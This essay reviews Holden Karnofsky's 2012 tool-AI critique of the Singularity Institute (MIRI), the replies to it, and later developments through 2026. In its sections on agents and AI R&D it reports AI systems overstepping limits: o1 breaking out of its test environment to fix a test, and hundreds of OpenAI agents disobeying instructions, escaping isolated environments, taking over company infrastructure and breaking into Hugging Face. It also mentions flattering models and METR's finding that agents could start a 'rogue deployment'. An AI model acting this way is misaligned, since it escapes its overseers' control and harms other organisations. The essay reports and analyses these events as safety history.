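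The person using the tool may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By Gwern's account, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games from around 2007, and the human players now mostly prepare openings.

Gwern's other argument, which continued from "Dreams of Friendliness", was that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. Choosing what to compute, which examples to learn from and what new data to collect are all actions, and systems that can make these choices learn better. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength and into positions that had never appeared in the human games. He also offered a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool, because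 it can always choose to do nothing but communicate.

The economic argument seems to me the stronger of the two. The proof works only if the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and it covers performance but not safety. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Karnofsky had already accepted learning by trial and error for problems of that kind. The language models behind today's chatbots got much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which is a very tool-like way to learn.

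### From chatbots to agents

Events followed a sequence that Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had sketched in advance. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he recalls expecting that models that predict text well would become chatbots, then chatbots that write notes to themselves and search the web, and then groups of agents that call on each other and review each other's work.

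The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 were a lot like Karnofsky's default. They answered questions, and a person decided what to do with the answers. Companies then put the same kind of model inside a loop much like Tallinn's. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next command. Programmers can therefore separate the answer from its execution, as Karnofsky said, even though a neural network does not produce a list of actions with scores. But he was wrong to expect them to leave out the execution.

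AI companies are trying to make their models agentic for the reason that Yudkowsky and Gwern gave. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that users want agentic models and that building them makes business sense. It adds that training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behaviour whether or not the developers want it. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

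Agents can now handle long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed that the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse where the work called for judgment. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. They were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

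Agents that can do long programming tasks have come before any superhuman "philosopher AI", which counts against Karnofsky's hope that such an AI would overtake the Institute's work before anyone built a dangerous agent. But this order also gives some support to his argument about measurement. Models have improved fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and trial and error works much less well where nobody can define success exactly.

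AI companies also use agents for their own work. For an assessment described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge. Later that year, as Muehlhauser recounts in *How prescient was the early AI safety community* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI's agents disobeyed their instructions and hacked out of isolated test environments. They took over parts of the company's infrastructure and broke into another company, Hugging Face.

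This is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's belief that people connect software to the world only once they are very confident that it is safe. He also misjudged who would build agents. He expected a greedy programmer with no interest in safety theory, and a first mover who might win outright. Instead, at least four large companies with highly capable models have built agents. They let outsiders assess the risks, and some of them, including Anthropic, pay for a good deal of safety research.

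### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence on self-improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

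Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this. METR looked at how fast scores rose on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
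| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the increase. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

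All of this is uncertain. METR called its 80% figure tentative and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the central judgment. I trust the direction more than the factor of two. METR's companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), supports the same direction. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

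Developers are using early systems as programmers in a long, iterative process, almost exactly as Tallinn predicted. Karnofsky's prediction has held up less well. Models that fail METR's tests of judgment are not the AGI he had in mind, but they already speed up the work on their successors. He could still be right in a narrower sense, since he was talking about a program that improves its general intelligence without human help or slow experiments in the real world. Nobody has tested that claim, because Anthropic's researchers still take part in the work. But it offers little comfort, because people and agents working together can also speed up AI development a lot.

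### How later writers scored the dispute

The verdicts depend a good deal on when people wrote them. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, West credited Karnofsky with an early prediction that partly foresaw the boom in generative AI (*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*). But West thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

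People who replied to West that year disagreed. One thought both camps had been fairly wrong, because single systems had become far more general than the tool camp expected but were still "extremely non-agentic". That was a reasonable description of a chatbot in 2023, but it no longer fits. Another was confident that development was heading towards agents by default, and promised to admit a big mistake if the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete five years later. The arrival of agents settled the question in less than three years.

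In the summer of 2026 Muehlhauser had Anthropic's Claude assess several early texts on AI risk, and published the results without vetting them. He left out Karnofsky's post but included the Omohundro paper that Karnofsky had criticised. According to his summary, Claude found that some of the drives Omohundro predicted have now appeared, though in AI systems that are not built the way Omohundro expected. Karnofsky was right that a definition cannot prove that AGI will have goals, but that turned out to be a bad reason to expect that it wouldn't.

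## The post's other objections, the Institute's answers and Karnofsky's change of mind

The tool proposal was the second of three main objections Karnofsky raised to the Institute's case. The other two concerned its plan to develop a theory of Friendliness in advance. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that this theory would fail if anyone relied on it, and also a more than 90% chance that nobody ever would.

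### One attempt at a Friendly AI

In his first objection, Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the Institute's plan goes as well as it could, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument for the AGI's Friendliness before anyone switches it on. He still thought there was a more than 90% chance that the result would be about as bad as an Unfriendly AI.

He admitted that he had no tight argument for this. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who had compared the problem to cryptography, where even after decades of practice, people still find mistakes in their proofs that a scheme is secure or in their definition of "secure". Karnofsky added that programmers might formalise their values correctly and find out too late that the values were catastrophic. Or the utility function might be fine, but the AGI's model of the world might contain an error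 that only shows up once the AGI has changed a lot.

His main intuition was that complex plans usually fail without feedback. As a made-up example, suppose a design rests on 22 independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true. The chance that all are true is 0.9²², or about 10%. Programmers who get only one attempt will therefore fail about nine times out of ten, while those who can test the design will find and fix the bad assumptions. Having 100 people check the argument helps less than it seems to if they share the same blind spots.

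Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know this in advance. He argued that the difficulty must be finite, because people want a limited number of things and the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions. He also thought Karnofsky might have misunderstood what the proofs were for. Proving that an AI's goals stay stable when it rewrites its code wouldn't make it safe, he said, because an AI pursuing most goals that sound good would still kill everyone. He thought most of the work was in choosing the right thing to prove, and he also wanted the AI to have some ability to detect its makers' errors.

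This is a good reply to the 90% figure, which Karnofsky never really supported, though a weaker one to his point about feedback. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for guessing wrong, but Karnofsky's whole worry was that there would be a penalty. A decade later, Yudkowsky himself stressed that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try, which is very close to Karnofsky's first objection.

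*Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012) gave a different answer. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and listed further ways it could fail, such as an AI's values changing for the worse when it revises its basic picture of what the world contains. But he thought that not trying would almost certainly produce an Unfriendly AI, so even a small chance of success was an improvement. The first objection therefore works only if there is a safer alternative, and Karnofsky's alternative was tool AI. If tool AI fails as an alternative, Muehlhauser argued, the objection shows only that Friendliness research can reduce the risk without removing it, which the Institute already believed.

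Karnofsky did not accept this. He argued that even if tools were no safer, somebody might be working on a different approach that was, or better technology might make one possible later. He seems right that there were options other than the Institute's plan and no precautions.

Some LessWrong readers also raised the possibility that a failed attempt could be worse than no attempt. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a 2012 discussion thread, one of them gave a universe without minds a value of zero. On that scale, an AI indifferent to people would leave the world at about zero, but an *almost* Friendly AI might keep people alive in terrible conditions. Another commenter thought the easiest way to build an evil AI was to aim for a Friendly one and get a sign wrong. If a program is meant to maximise human welfare W and a programmer writes −W by mistake, it will act to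 make people miserable. Nobody in the thread showed how likely this was, but the possibility undermines the assumption that trying can only help.

### Would the theory ever matter?

Karnofsky's third objection was that the Institute's scenario needed many things to be true together, in particular a sudden jump from specialised programs to AGI. If specialised programs kept improving instead, they might change the world so much, or help people prepare so well, that nobody would need the earlier theory. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

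Even a sudden jump might not make the theory useful. Karnofsky pointed out that programmers often cannot separate a program's intelligence from its helpfulness. As far as he knew, Watson's makers could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. Friendliness might therefore come "baked in" to any AGI that worked. He thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

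Tallinn had already answered part of this in the exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. He said that human intelligence had transformed the planet, so he couldn't imagine that machines as far above humans as humans are above insects would leave it unchanged. He thought the burden of proof lay on anyone who claimed that the Institute's work could not be useful.

Muehlhauser replied that the case for the Institute did not need a sudden jump. He reduced it to four claims:

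1. Machines will eventually perform most tasks.
2. They won't necessarily do what people like.
3. People can do things now to improve the odds.
4. They should do them now, because the work may take a long time and the change may come quickly.

He called this case disjunctive, meaning that several independent routes lead to the same conclusion. For instance, rapid change could come from AI improving itself, or from a "computing overhang", in which somebody writes the first AGI when there is already enough hardware to run billions of copies at once.

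This is only half right, because the alternatives are among the arguments for each claim, and all four claims still have to hold. Suppose each claim has three independent arguments, each with a 50% chance of being sound. Then each claim holds with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, and all four hold with probability 0.875⁴, or about 59%. With one argument per claim, the probability would be about 6%. Muehlhauser's version is therefore much more robust than the one Karnofsky attacked, but also much less specific. It supports having *somebody* work on AI risk but does little to show whether a theory of utility functions is the right work.

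Karnofsky was mostly right about the theory. Today's models learn from data and feedback, so nobody writes their utility functions by hand or proves anything about their goals before running them. He was also partly right that helpfulness would be built in, since the same training makes a chatbot both capable and useful.

But he was wrong to expect the underlying distinction to become unimportant. Models that flatter their users and agents that break out of test environments are capable systems that don't do what people want. Training on feedback gives developers many chances to notice such problems, as Karnofsky wanted, but it can also cause them.

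### Who should work on the problem

Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had misunderstood what the Institute's specialists would do. In the first point of his reply, he argued that tools and agents need mostly the same expertise. A Friendly AI specialist is somebody who can read the equations for a system like AIXI and see that it would seize control of its own reward channel. A planning Oracle also needs a model of the world, and somebody must make sure it correctly identifies the user in that model. Yudkowsky compared separating the two jobs to supposing that an expert in selling oranges could not help a company that sells bananas. He would build nearly the same team for either project, with less emphasis on self-modification if the AI wasn't going to rewrite itself.

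His fourth point was that society should have full-time specialists in this, just as it has specialists in pricing interest-rate options or, like Karnofsky, in evaluating charities. Even deciding to build a tool would require them, because someone has to work out how much safety a human approval step adds. He did not think a "philosophical AI" could replace them. A correct answer from such a system about which AI to build would settle the whole problem, so building a system that answers correctly is probably as hard as the problem itself.

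These are decent arguments for the profession. In his answer, Karnofsky distinguished three missions the Institute might have: building a Friendly AI itself, developing a theory for others to use, or reducing AI risk in whatever way works. The broader the mission, the harder it is for a donor to say what the organisation should deliver and whether it has. The donor then has to rely more on the general quality of the people, so Karnofsky set a higher bar. He also compared the Institute with every charity that asks for donations, not only the few that worked on AI.

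Wei Dai asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would meet his standards, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if the Institute's donors withheld their money. This was a fair challenge, because holding out for standards that no existing group meets may mean that nobody does the work.

### The case against the organisation

Karnofsky thought the Institute failed this test for several reasons. The first was that it had published an enormous amount without clearly answering any of his three objections, although raising awareness of AI risk was one of its main goals. Muehlhauser agreed that the arguments were often vague. He said that clear writing required money and unusual people who were good enough to do the research and willing to accept a charity's pay. But he thought the Institute had raised more awareness through Yudkowsky's blog posts on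 rationality and his Harry Potter fan fiction than it could have with precise academic papers.

Karnofsky also objected that few impressive people had endorsed the Institute's specific views. Supporters mentioned the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no statement from either that Friendliness theory mattered, and their talks made him suspect that neither thought so. Muehlhauser mostly conceded the point and said that the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He found it more impressive that the leading AI textbook discussed work by the Institute's researchers.

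Karnofsky also wanted the Institute to test itself against the outside world, for example by creating a product people would pay for. Its new strategic plan had goals like "publish more papers", which nobody could use to hold the Institute to account. Muehlhauser answered that commercial products would distract from the mission and that research on events 30 years away can't get quick feedback, though he wanted more feedback wherever it was feasible.

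Karnofsky's most personal criticism was that the Institute's staff and supporters seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. He had read and enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's posts on rationality, but he didn't think they showed that Yudkowsky was rational, any more than good essays about basketball show that their author can play. He would have been more impressed by successful companies, major prizes or clear innovations. He suspected that this overconfidence led the Institute to dismiss its critics and hire people who already agreed with it.

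Muehlhauser replied, citing psychological research, that rationality predicts success only weakly. He added that inheriting a billion dollars works better. Karnofsky thought rationality strongly predicted success among people as privileged as most of the Institute's supporters. More importantly, Muehlhauser admitted that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality and had run the organisation quite irrationally at times.

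Karnofsky also complained that the staff spent most of their time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books instead of AI theory. Muehlhauser said this was deliberate. He argued that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the Institute first had to build a community that could supply both.

Finally, Karnofsky raised the theft of $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, equal to about 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. He saw this as a major failure of hiring or financial controls, and he had found no satisfactory public explanation. Muehlhauser explained that two former employees had taken the money. In 2012 the Institute won judgments ordering them to repay all of it, but it had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. It had also merged its accounts, and at least three staff members and the treasurer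 now checked them regularly. Readers learned in the comments that no outside accountant had audited the books, and that the Institute was hiring a bookkeeper to make an audit possible.

### Giving on a tiny chance

Some supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered much because the Institute's goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success made it a good investment. Muehlhauser's reply cites the kind of figure behind this argument, a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that human extinction would mean the loss of the equivalent of more than 10¹⁶ lives. A donation that lowered the risk by one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) would then be worth more than 10,000 lives, which no ordinary charity could match.

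Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, Yudkowsky's name for a problem in which somebody asks for your money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. He had rejected such reasoning in earlier posts, arguing roughly that a very uncertain estimate should barely change what you already believe about similar projects.

A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose that charities typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a rough calculation gives 1,000 units for a new charity. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, you should average the two numbers, weighting each by one over its variance:

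| Standard deviation of the new estimate | Weight relative to the starting belief | Best guess after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | about 1.001 |

The very uncertain estimate changes almost nothing, but this result depends a lot on the bell curve. If a few charities do thousands of times more good than the rest, a surprising estimate deserves more weight.

Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, another prominent figure at the Institute, had also agreed that the argument from tiny chances was invalid, and Muehlhauser said the Institute claimed that its probability of a large impact was *not* tiny. Their disagreement with Karnofsky was therefore about how likely the Institute's work was to help.

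Karnofsky did think that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause. He advised donors committed to it to use a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity where donors give money now and recommend grants later. They could put "existential risk" in the fund's name, so that organisations would know money was available if they were good enough.

Muehlhauser worried that the charity running the account might ignore the donor's wishes. Karnofsky doubted that Vanguard, Schwab or Fidelity would do so, and Muehlhauser agreed after looking into it. He still thought donors would do better to help the Institute reform, because a new organisation would have to gain supporters and experience from scratch.

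### What changed by 2016

The post became the most-upvoted article on LessWrong up to that time, according to the Alignment Forum. The Institute had started to reform before the post appeared. Muehlhauser wrote in a comment under the post that, compared with its state before September 2011, the organisation was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". The Institute also moved its rationality training into a separate group, the Center for Applied Rationality, and renamed itself MIRI.

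Karnofsky kept talking to the Institute's staff. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013) published, he asked whether MIRI should plan to build its own Friendly AI or produce research for everyone, whether its technical problems were worth solving, and whether it was engaging the right community. He had moved to San Francisco that year and was by then meeting more people who worked on AI.

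Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016) that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. His fuller account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, traces his mistake to two assumptions he made in 2012, that important topics have experts and that the relevant experts ignored MIRI because they knew of a strong argument against it. His best guess was that this argument had something to do with tools and agents. Friends in technical fields had often found the tool idea intuitive.

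He then found that AI researchers mostly had no such argument. Many had never thought about the problem, or were afraid of seeming unserious. He expected them to ignore or attack Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, since its message was so similar to MIRI's. Instead it got a lot of positive attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher answer the book with anything like his tool argument, so he came to doubt that the distinction mattered much. An AI safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 persuaded him further.

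This is good evidence about why experts had been silent, but weak evidence about whether tools would work. His technical reason is better. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, an effective agent might be much easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. In 2012 he had known that both problems were possible but had thought them unlikely.

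Karnofsky still saw some potential in tool AI, though he now thought the approach was more likely to prove infeasible. He also still valued feedback and thought that much of the effective altruism community, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, gave it too little weight. But reading history had convinced him that people sometimes achieve a lot through reasoning alone. He also thought MIRI had become better run and more focused.

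### The grants to MIRI

GiveWell Labs had by then become the Open Philanthropy Project, with Karnofsky among its leaders. In August 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, about as much as the Institute had spent in a whole year when he interviewed its staff in 2011. MIRI (2016) called it the largest grant in its history. More followed:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | General support for one year |
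| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support over three years |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Helping programmers retrain for AI safety work |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support over two years |

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about the research, after reviewing five of what MIRI considered its best recent papers and results. All five belonged to MIRI's "agent foundations" programme, which studied the theory of ideal reasoning and decision-making. The technical advisers thought the programme had limited potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other research. Open Philanthropy reported that they also agreed it was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This criticism is close to Karnofsky's third objection, and the progress of deep learning since then has made it look stronger.

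Open Philanthropy gave the money anyway because MIRI had been early to describe the problem of giving AI the right values, might improve its research, and could bring more people into the field. When it renewed its support, Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it had kept the first grant small partly because a larger one might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended. In 2019, it still saw much the same advantages and drawbacks. So although Karnofsky changed his mind about the danger and the organisation, his foundation did not come to accept MIRI's theory.

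Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and joined Anthropic in 2025. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, commented on a draft of the 2012 post. MIRI has moved its main effort from technical research to persuading the public and governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.
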